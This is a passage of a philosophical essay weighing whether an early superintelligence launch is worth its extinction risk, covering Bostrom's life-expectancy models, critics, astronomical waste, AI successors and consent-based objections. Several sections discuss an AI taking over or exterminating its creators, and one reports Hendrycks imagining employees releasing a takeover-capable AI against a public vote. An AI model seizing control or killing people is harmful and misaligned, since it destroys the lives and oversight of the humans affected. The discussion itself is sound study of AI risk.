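A launch would be a better bet for some people than for others. An 85-year-old who has five years left and would gain 20 more from a successful launch should accept a risk of up to 80% if she thinks only of herself. A 20-year-old with 60 years left and the same gain should accept no more than 25%. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch, because they may die first. People in poverty or misery have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

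Many philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch because it gives extra weight to the people who have most reason to hurry. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years between them and rich countries, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average.

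The argument depends on what makes someone worse off. The old get priority if it is having few years left, and the young do if it is having lived only a short time. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the ten-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim merely from having lived less. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives the two equal claims. In rich countries this still tends to favour the old, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress to help them live longer than people now around 80.

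All of these comparisons rank people by how they would fare without a launch. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives actually turn out. A five-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had one of the shortest lives, so her loss would receive extra weight. On this ranking, priority for the worse off can count against launching.

People also care about each other. Suppose the 85-year-old values the life of her ten-year-old grandchild, who has 65 years left, as much as her own. If each would gain 20 years, the grandmother's cutoff drops from 80% to 36%. But if the grandchild values her grandmother's life equally, her cutoff should rise from 24% to the same 36%. Bostrom concludes that the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out across the population, which is plausible as long as only living relatives count.

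The "full cup" view, as he calls it, would favour delay. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living far beyond that age adds little. Most of the extra centuries then lose their value, and the young could lose decades they would probably have had anyway. A healthy 30-year-old who expects to reach seventy would gain no years that count. If success made the rest of her life 10% better, she should accept a risk of at most 9%.

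Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with the frailty, pain and loneliness that now come with it, and that rejuvenation would remove these. He also cites evidence that people close to death still want the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health (Tsevat et al., 1998).

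The hospital study is good evidence against the view that extra years of life stop adding value after seventy, though it doesn't show what a 700th year is worth. Setting the limit higher would not by itself justify caution. If only the next 200 years counted, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would still be 80%. To bring it down to 5%, the limit would have to be just two years above the average person's remaining life expectancy.

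### What people care about

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!*, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He first objects that the paper considers only people alive today, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to make philosophers take the far future seriously. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if a disaster might come before they publish the rest of the analysis.

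Haggstrom's second objection would hold even if only existing people mattered. The model measures how long and how well people live, but people also care about what happens after they die. Haggstrom himself cares about future generations, while Bostrom accounts only for people's concern for others who are alive. Haggstrom expects that the average person, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that overriding such answers in the name of people's true interests would be paternalism that could kill them. He also faults the paper for ignoring consent.

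Haggstrom offers no survey to support his guess about the average person, and someone who refused might not believe they would get the thousand years. But concern for the future can be added to the model. Suppose a person values humanity's survival after her death as much as all her own remaining years. If every year counts equally, her cutoff falls only from 97.1% to 94.4%, because the 1,400 years she could gain are worth far more to her than both combined. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 28%. The objection therefore damages the moderate versions of the argument much more than the extreme one, unless people care about humanity's future many times more than about their own lives.

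The difficulty is easier to see in a historical case. Suppose the people of 1500 had been offered a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, with a 90% risk of extinction. The average person's life expectancy would have been 140 years, far more than she had left otherwise, so under the simple model she should have accepted. Probably nobody alive today would then have been born, but on a strict person-affecting view that is no objection.

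Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament, and thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies. He grants that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. To the charge that the surgery analogy disregards the patient's wishes, he answers that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from a study of the odds.

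This is a fair defence of the calculations, since philosophers routinely follow a single assumption to its conclusions, but a weaker defence of how the paper presents them. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, yet he sums up his findings as practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause before deploying it. In his conclusion, he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this depends on the view he has adopted. A reader could easily mistake what follows from one part of a moral view for an overall judgement about what to do.

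### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Another objection is that the model would justify what almost anyone would call mass murder. Bostrom writes in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity another 1,400 years each by killing everybody else. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years per person, which is more than 40, so the killing would be justified under the model.

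The gamble is even worse in one respect, because the massacre would leave about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. So anyone who would accept the gamble and cares even slightly about future generations seems to have no grounds for refusing the massacre. The two are also equivalent in Jones's models.

Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out who gains and who loses, as well as the falling value of extra years, so he goes on to build more complicated models. He adds that going out to kill people may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the numbers match. The massacre would also produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, and some people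 object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

The first reply is correct about the 97%, but adding curvature does not remove the problem. With a γ of 0.26 and no discounting, killing 92% of humanity would still count as worthwhile in the model, though killing 97% would not. The moral distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is serious, but it supports a bystander who declines to stop a launch more than the developer who carries it out. Inequality is also a real difference, but it is hard to see why 240 million more deaths would improve matters by making everyone's fate equal. On all three replies, expected years of life cannot settle the question alone. Anyone who uses the model to defend a launch needs a further principle for when it is permissible to risk some people's lives so that others can live longer.

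### Whether only superintelligence can bring the medicine

The arithmetic supports accepting a considerable risk for a much longer life if a person expects to die within decades, gives distant years substantial weight, and could not get the longer life in any other way. The last condition depends on what medicine can achieve without superintelligence. The simple model gives people 40 more years in that case, so it assumes that other research will do almost nothing to extend the lives of anyone now alive.

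Let s be the chance that a person alive today will receive the same rejuvenation without the launch. Never launching is then worth about s × 1,400 + (1 − s) × 40 years. If every year counts equally, launching comes out ahead only if

p < (1 − s) × 97.1%

The cutoff falls to 73% if s is 25%, to about 49% if s is 50%, and to just under 10% if s is 90%. If the treatment is certain to come anyway, no risk is worth taking. The treatment has to arrive while the person is still alive, so s is lower for an 80-year-old than for a child, and older people have a stronger reason to accept the risk.

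Bostrom acknowledges that an effective anti-ageing therapy from another source could justify a much later launch. It might come from ordinary medical research, weaker AI or specialised uses of advanced AI that stop short of full deployment. Even before a therapy arrived, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Their risk of death over those 50 years would then be lower than it is over ten years today.

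He models what would follow from such a breakthrough but gives no probability for it. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face some of the same delays, but in the simple model they are available on the day of the launch.

Cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later, is another possible route. If preservation had a 5% chance of giving someone another 1,400 years, it would add 70 years to their expected life without endangering anyone else. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later, but points out that few people choose cryonics and that research on ageing has so far moved slowly. Both are reasons to set s low for people already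 old, but a child born this year has most of a century in which medicine could improve.

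## The argument from the future that extinction would destroy

Counting the lives a launch might save leaves out everyone not yet born. If the launch caused extinction, those people would never exist, and many think this makes extinction far worse than the deaths alone would. In a world of eight billion people, a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 800 million have the same expected number of deaths. But after the 800 million deaths, the 7.2 billion survivors would make up the loss in about 11 years if their numbers grew by 1% a year, while after extinction nobody would be left to do so. Jones concedes that his models leave this difference out.

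How much worse extinction is depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million would be born each year. Over another million years, that would be 100 trillion lives, more than 12,000 for each person alive now. On an impersonal view that gives all those lives equal weight, the deaths of people alive now would be a tiny part of the loss.

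Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people agree that extinction would be a tragedy more readily than they agree on why. One explanation adds up the future lives that extinction would prevent, and it gives by far the lowest cutoffs.

### Why safety outweighs speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives an advanced civilisation could support if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that the supercluster has about 10^13 stars. Using technology that other researchers had already outlined, a computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17 operations a second. All the stars together could then run 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means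 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second. Bostrom also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that standard utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, including faster technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying technology by a few decades would remove only a tiny fraction of the lives that could be lived, while extinction would remove all of them. If the future lasts one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

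By the same reasoning, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by more than one in 20 million. The number of lives per century cancels out because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. Someone who finds 10^38 simulated minds absurd can therefore still accept the argument if they expect the future to be very long.

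The paper's title has caused some confusion. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying our spread into space, but people now usually mean the value lost if we never spread there, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Bostrom also said in 2003 that the paper's conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, because people now alive benefit from a very good future only if it arrives before they die. Someone who holds that view has to balance safety against speed, and Bostrom tried to find that balance in his later work on the timing of superintelligence.

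### How long the future might be

The case for waiting is weaker if humanity has little future to lose. At an extinction risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving is five in six for the next century, 25 in 36 for the next two, and so on, which adds up to an expected five further centuries. At 100 million births a year, that is 50 billion people, about six times as many as are alive now, so extinction would still be much worse than its death toll alone suggests. But with so short a future, a 50-year delay could lose nearly a tenth of the future's expected value, and it would have to lower the risk by several percentage points to be worthwhile.

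A constant annual risk of extinction reduces the expected value of the future in the same way as a discount rate. At 0.1% a year of either, an endless future of steady value is worth only as much as 1,000 years without discounting or risk. Bostrom claims that his conclusion can hold with some discounting. It can if the rate is very low or eventually falls towards zero, but the rates economists normally use would remove almost all the value of the billion years.

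So anyone who gives the far future astronomical value has to believe that the danger will pass. Jones cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on reducing them. If the one-in-six risk lasted for two centuries and then dropped to one in 10,000, humanity could expect to survive for roughly 700,000 years.

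Superintelligence might end the dangerous period, so people who care about the far future have a strong reason to want it eventually. They should still prefer a late, safe launch to an early, dangerous one, unless waiting is itself very dangerous. At a risk of one in six per century, a 50-year wait carries a 9% chance of extinction from other causes, and the launch would have to become safer by about that much to compensate. The argument therefore supports whichever path gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Delay is the safer path only if other risks are fairly low or if the extra time makes the launch much safer.

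### When concern for the future favours the gamble

One might expect anyone who gives more weight to the future to accept less risk of extinction, but in Jones's model the opposite happens once AI also lengthens life. These are his cutoffs for an AI that delivers infinite consumption, with a utility curvature of 2:

| What AI delivers | Ordinary discounting | Much less discounting |
|---|---|---|
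| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Infinite consumption and mortality halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

The cutoffs in the top row fall because wealth can add only a limited amount of value. With less discounting, the gap between life without AI and the ceiling of 7 adds up to about 39 points over all future years, while the whole future at the ceiling is worth about 1,273 points. Infinite consumption would gain those 39 points, so it is worth a risk of at most 39/1,273, or 3.1%. As discounting falls further, the value of the future grows without limit but the total gap never exceeds 50 points, so the cutoff shrinks towards zero.

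Halving mortality makes the population grow by an extra half a percentage point a year forever, so after 1,000 years it would be about 150 times as large as it would have been without AI. In the example with little discounting, the net rate at which future years lose weight falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, and a future at the ceiling is worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000. The future without AI is worth about 1,234, so the planner would accept a 91.2% risk of extinction to get the future with AI.

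Jones anticipates the objection that endless population growth produces the result. He describes a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population then doubles once and stays at that level. If future years count fully, the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%, because a successful launch makes the whole future twice as large.

This reply shows that population growth isn't essential, but both examples assume that people who refuse the gamble will never get longer lives another way. Suppose that in the second example ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century later, and that humanity would last another 10,000 years. Launching now would gain only the extra population of the first century, so the cutoff would fall from 50% to 0.5%, or to 0.005% if humanity would last a million years. Concern for the far future therefore supports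 a large gamble only when the benefit is permanent and nobody could get it later by safer means.

### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Many people doubt that there is anything bad about a happy person never existing. The philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that preventing happy people from existing does not make extinction wrong, since never existing cannot harm a merely possible person. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* raises objections to both of them. Even if Finneron-Burns and Frick are right, extinction could be terrible for other reasons.

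One reason extinction would be bad is the loss of what humanity might achieve. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's description of people who care more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress than about total happiness. For them, extinction would be very bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would have come in future centuries. She also discusses Bruce Tonn's idea of humanity's unfinished business, meaning the things people have made and could still improve. A scientist may spend her career on a disease that she doesn't expect anyone to cure in her lifetime. If humanity died out next year, her work would lose most of its point. So even someone who holds a person-affecting view has some reason to care about what comes later, because the ruin of the scientist's project makes her own life go worse.

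Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. If extinction were bad only because it prevents happy lives, many trillions of people living at once before humanity died out would be as good as the same number living over a much longer period. Most people would see a great difference. Frick can explain it, because someone who cherishes a thing wants it to last and need not want more of it. Finneron-Burns points out that humans, unlike monuments, die. She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Respect for humanity would thus give people a reason to ensure there are later generations, without requiring them to create as many people as possible.

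These reasons are harder to quantify, but they can greatly lower the cutoff without making all other concerns trivial. In the earlier example, success scored 200 and the alternative 100, so the cutoff was 50%. If the continuation of human culture adds 900 points to both, the cutoff drops to about 9%. A defender of building superintelligence could reply that better science and art are also a reason to want it, but those achievements could still come after a delay.

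Finneron-Burns also shows that survival alone may not preserve what people value. She imagines a virus that permanently removes everyone's ability to reason, and a world where everyone leads a wretched life. The species survives in both cases, but she would say humanity has ended. A launch that left people alive in either condition would destroy much of what these arguments are meant to protect.

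### How much a government can ask of the living

If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, it seems to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think the argument "overshoots" for this reason. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Very cautious regulation of technology might also deprive people of cures. Most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could adopt and maintain such a policy.

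They argue that governments should prevent catastrophes for the sake of people already alive. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1% chance that an American alive today will die in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

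Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is still $646 billion, and about $517 billion of it would go to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, they find that the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

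The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction, which is their judgement rather than a measurement. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Even a reduction of 0.06 points would cover the cost, so the estimate has some room for error. But most of their itemised budget would go towards preventing pandemics, with only about $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

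Cost-benefit analysis that counts only living people gives governments a good reason to spend money on safety, but it could also approve a launch with a 1% risk of extinction in return for a permanent 10% rise in consumption, as in Jones's first model. Anyone who wants to rule out such a launch needs a further reason, such as the value of future generations or the lack of consent.

Shulman and Thornley's objection also concerns what governments can do, and it leaves open whether the argument about the future is correct. A private developer can delay a launch without winning an election, and its staff can give future generations as much weight as they think right. Voters may also want caution for their own reasons. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, if enough people now alive are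 willing to pay for them.

### Whether AI could carry on without us

All of this assumes that human extinction would leave nothing of value behind. An asteroid might do that, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the astronomical waste argument therefore doesn't carry over to AI. Civilisation could continue under AI control and spread between galaxies, so human extinction would not necessarily destroy all future moral value.

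Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include such successors. Finneron-Burns reports that Bostrom uses the term for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and that Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. Derek Shiller goes furthest, arguing that if artificial minds would live much better lives than humans, humans should bring about their own extinction to free resources for those minds.

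The cutoff also depends on w, the fraction of the future's value that AI successors would preserve, where 0 means nothing and 1 means as much as a successful launch with humans still alive. Extinction would destroy only 1 − w of that value, so the cutoff without successors has to be divided by 1 − w. In the earlier example that gave a million points to future generations, the cutoff was about 0.01%. It rises to 0.1% if AI successors would preserve 90% of the value, and to 1% if they would preserve 99%. Accepting a 10% risk would require a w of at least 99.9%. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the AIs would feel nothing, and otherwise expects them to do as well as humans, has a w of 50%, which only doubles the original cutoff to about 0.02%.

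For someone who cares mainly about the far future, a large risk is therefore acceptable only if AIs would do almost as well as humans or better. Hendrycks thinks that people in the AI industry believe they would. He distinguishes accelerationists, who want more intelligence in the universe and see AI as the next stage of evolution, from utilitarians, who want more well-being and suspect that AIs could have more of it than humans. Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award, has said that "we should not resist succession". Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These figures are his guesses, and no survey supports them.

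Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their views are more common among AI leaders and sound kinder. He cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do. The paper describes a compromise that would give these minds 99.99% of all resources and leave humans the rest. Hendrycks thinks a utilitarian forced to choose between the two groups would almost certainly choose the AIs. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control and utilitarian employees responding by releasing an AI that can take over.

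He makes a good case that a few people with unusual values should not gamble with everyone's future, but a weaker one that utilitarians in AI companies would do so. He admits that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Shulman, one of his main examples, wants longtermists (people especially concerned with the long-run future) to commit to a catastrophe policy based on what present citizens are willing to pay for. Someone planning to overrule the voters would be unlikely to recommend that. The unpopularity of a conclusion also does not show that an AI's well-being would matter less than a human's.

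Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, weights each being's well-being by how closely one is connected to that being. That would favour humans over most AIs. It would presumably also give little weight to people born in 10,000 years, and so weaken the argument from the future as well as the argument for successors.

Finneron-Burns rejects successors without relying on a general theory of whose well-being counts. She grants that machines might reason, make discoveries and flourish. But she draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to argue that it can matter to us that humans are the ones doing these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. On her account, intelligent life without humans is no better than extinction. Many people will share the feeling of kinship behind this view, but it is hard to see how that feeling could make a galaxy full of happy minds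 worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reply that works even for someone who cares about all minds equally. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book, they say they value the welfare of all minds and hope that humanity will one day build minds that surpass its own. But they doubt that a rushed superintelligence would be conscious, or that it would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds if it were. Soares tells a story about an AI that turns galaxies into elaborate puppet shows with no one to watch them. Such an AI might also destroy any alien civilisations it encountered, which would make its future worse than an empty one.

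Their doubt has particular force here because the successors would take over when there is least reason to expect them to create anything good. If a superintelligence kills everyone against its makers' wishes, its makers have failed to give it the goals they intended. Optimism about AI in general is therefore a poor guide to the value of a future run by an AI that has exterminated its creators. The killing doesn't prove that such a future would be worthless, since a ruthless species might still go on to live well.

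Even someone confident that artificial minds could flourish has little reason to hurry. If a civilisation of such minds could last a billion years, waiting a century to learn how to create it well would take up one ten-millionth of that time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see no real conflict between protecting people alive today and hoping for other kinds of minds later, because backing away from superintelligence for now would serve both.

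## The argument that nobody may impose this risk

Bostrom's surgery analogy fails to account for consent, since eight billion people could not refuse the launch of an AI the way a patient can refuse an operation. This matters even if one accepts every number in his tables. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her, even if the expected benefit outweighs the risk and the operation succeeds.

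TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *AI eye-opener*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, concluded that governments cannot leave decisions about humanity's future to technology companies. Both complaints could hold even if a launch had positive expected value, just as it is wrong to bet a neighbour's savings without asking, even at favourable odds.

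In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) distinguishes between "risk" as a noun and as a verb. Risk analysts use the noun for a quantity they can calculate and add up. With the verb, it also matters who is risking what, and to whom it belongs. Risking your life to earn myself a fortune is morally different from risking my own, even if the probability of death is the same.

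### What an average leaves out

Expected value has a good defence in ordinary policy, where chance variations mostly cancel out over many separate events. In one of Hansson's examples, a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. There are so many journeys that compulsory belts will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. The defence fails for a nuclear war or anything else that could end human life, because no later successes could make up for the loss. People may still choose to follow expected value in such a case, but they can't justify it by long-run results.

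An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole country outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm and get only a small share of the benefits, but a standard risk-benefit analysis doesn't account for this unequal distribution. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* contrasts two principles. Under the collectivist principle, a risk to someone is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to her or others. Under the individualist principle, she must gain more than she loses. The factory could therefore be acceptable under the collectivist principle even if its neighbours lose overall, but a single neighbour who loses more than she gains would make it unacceptable under the individualist one.

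An imaginary launch shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the extinction risk is 5%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports as the median answer when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Suppose also that seven in ten people are old or ill enough to gain 20 years of life from a successful launch. The other three in ten are young and healthy, and would gain only two years because ordinary medicine would bring them most of the same treatments in time.

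| | Old or ill (70%) | Young and healthy (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a launch | 30 | 60 |
| Years left if the launch succeeds | 50 | 62 |
| Expected years with a 5% risk | 47.5 | 58.9 |
| Expected change | +17.5 | −1.1 |

The average person would gain about 12 years, so the launch easily passes the collectivist test. It fails the individualist test because each young person would lose a little more than a year.

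### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson looks for a position between the two principles. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, when you and I drive, we put each other in slight danger, but we both gain from living in a society where people can drive. You don't have to benefit from my trip to the shops, as long as the whole arrangement benefits you.

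The young person's lost year therefore doesn't settle the matter, since she might get something else in return. If success also made her life about 2% better, which a modest share of the new wealth might do, the launch would leave her no worse off in expectation. Lowering the risk to 2% would also make up for the lost year, because she could then expect 60.8 years, compared with 60 without a launch.

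She would need a guarantee, however. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that compensation often helps to justify risky practices. Drivers, for example, carry insurance partly so that they can pay the people they injure. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any compensation for this risk has to come through the benefits of success. A developer would have to secure everyone's share of those benefits before the launch, rather than merely hope that governments will spread them.

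Making this risk fair is harder than making it benefit the people exposed to it. Drivers expose one another to similar dangers under rules that apply to all of them. But only a few companies could expose the world to extinction through superintelligence, and a farmer in Kenya has no comparable power over them and no say in their safety rules. A treaty that set common limits, shared the benefits and gave every country a vote might meet Hansson's standard, but a launch by one company on its own authority would not, even if the farmer benefited overall.

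### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon judge an action by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, so a million people's mild headaches cannot outweigh one person's death. This seems a promising basis for the young person's complaint, though contractualists disagree about how to treat risk, and some of their answers favour the launch.

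Suppose a disease will leave each of a million people with a permanent limp. A vaccine would prevent this but kill one of them, and nobody can know in advance which one. A contractualist who judges by each person's prospects (ex ante) will allow the vaccine, because a one-in-a-million risk of death is better for each person than a certain limp. One who judges by outcomes (ex post) may forbid it, because one person dies to spare others a limp, and no single limp is as bad as a death.

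Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach, on which people should choose the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim. A claim's strength depends on how much a policy improves or worsens that person's prospects. In the imaginary launch, an old person who is denied it loses 17.5 expected years, while a young person exposed to it loses 1.1. The old person's claim is far stronger, so the launch should go ahead.

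Because the approach ignores how many people have each claim, it can be more permissive than adding up everyone's gains and losses. If one person in a thousand stood to gain 17.5 years and everybody else lost 1.1, people would lose about a year on average, but the strongest individual claim would still belong to someone who wanted the launch. Few people would accept that giving a tiny minority the hope of a longer life could justify endangering everyone else. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues more generally that the approach has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes.

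Judging by outcomes seems to help the young person. She loses 60 years if the launch fails, while an old person misses out on 20 extra years if there is no launch, so her objection is three times as strong. However, building a bridge, running an ambulance service, or any other activity that might kill somebody would face a similar objection. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends this ex post approach but concedes that it seems to prohibit many activities that are valuable and intuitively permissible.

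One remedy is to weight each objection by the probability that somebody will end up with it. With the vaccine, somebody is certain to die, so that objection keeps its full weight. With extinction, either everyone would die or nobody would, so the young person's 60 years are weighted at 5%, which gives three years, and the old person's 20 years at 95%, which gives 19. On this version, the launch is permissible.

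The same version would rule out a launch that was certain to kill a random 5% of humanity, because somebody would be sure to lose 60 years, which outweighs anyone's loss of 20. Yet each person's risk of death would be 5%, the same as in a launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone. So this kind of contractualism is stricter about the certain deaths of 400 million people than about a 5% chance of extinction, although many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

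*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a different correction, which reduces a complaint only when the harm is a matter of objective chance, not when people merely don't know whether it will happen. A coin in the air has an objective chance of landing heads, but once it has landed under a cup, the result is settled. Superintelligence may be more like the landed coin, since much depends on goals the system already has when its makers launch it. If those goals would lead it to kill everyone, each person's complaint has nearly its full weight, and the makers' estimate of 5% reflects only their ignorance. The makers would then have a strong duty to find out what the system's goals would lead it to do.

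Contractualism therefore supports the objection less than it first appears to. The company may owe the young person a justification, but it has at least offered one if it points to the old person's much larger stake. She needs a reason why her life may not be used for other people's benefit at all.

### Rights against risk

A right provides that reason. If people have a right not to be killed, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. That right is hard to extend from killing someone to imposing a risk of death. Hansson takes up a question the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974: if harming a person would violate her rights, how small a chance of that harm would also violate them?

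A right against being put at risk cannot forbid every probability of harm above zero, because nobody could then drive through a town where other people live. A minimum probability, below which the right does not apply, would solve that problem, but it is hard to see how people who believe in such rights could justify one. Nozick pointed out that they set no minimum size for harms that are sure to happen, and hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson concludes that any limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

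This is a serious gap in the theory, but it matters less for a 5% risk of extinction than for most risks. According to *Risk Ethics*, it is intuitively wrong to drive with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian, but permissible when the chance is one in a billion. Wherever the line falls, 5% is much closer to one in ten than to one in a billion. On a rights view, the old can accept the danger for themselves but not for the young, and the launch is wrong as long as some people refuse, however much the others would gain.

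A strict version of this view still goes too far. Suppose a plague will kill everyone within a year unless someone releases an untested cure into the air, and the cure has a 5% chance of killing everyone at once. Releasing it seems right even if a few people object, since they will otherwise die too. Rights against risk must therefore weaken when refusal would be disastrous for the people who refuse. Bostrom compares humanity to people in that position, but the young person in the imaginary launch is not in it, because she has 60 good years ahead of her.

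A research project at Stockholm University suggests that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her own attitude to risk. A cautious person would have a stronger complaint than a daring one facing the same danger. People's attitudes to AI do seem to vary with their attitudes to risk. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), respondents who rated themselves more willing to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, were more supportive of further AI development. But a company cannot launch superintelligence only for the daring, so the most cautious people's rights would set the standard for everyone.

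If launching the AI would violate rights, a government could forbid it without first proving that a ban would maximise welfare. Laws against drunk driving already work like this, since the police may stop drunk drivers even though most of them get home without hitting anyone.

### Limits on other risks

Regulators have had to choose limits on risk even though philosophers cannot derive them. Hansson reports that the most common proposals treat a risk of death as a concern once it exceeds one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 5% risk is 5,000 times as high as one in 100,000 and 500 times as high as one in 10,000.

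Some of the cutoffs that economists calculate for a well-meaning planner are also far above these limits. The 0.28% cutoff in Growiec and Prettner's main case, which assumes an unusually high value of life, is still 280 times one in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner also note that Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10 to 25% in interviews, while their companies continue to develop AI.

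The customary limits do not transfer directly to superintelligence. Hansson stresses that they record what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable. Regulators also tend to apply them to hazards that do the people exposed little or no good, such as a chemical in drinking water. People accept much greater dangers from a treatment that might save their lives. *Risk Ethics* likewise calls it implausible to fix a limit without considering the benefits. So the old and ill could reasonably want a looser limit for launching superintelligence than for a pesticide. The young, who gain little, have less reason to depart from the usual limit.

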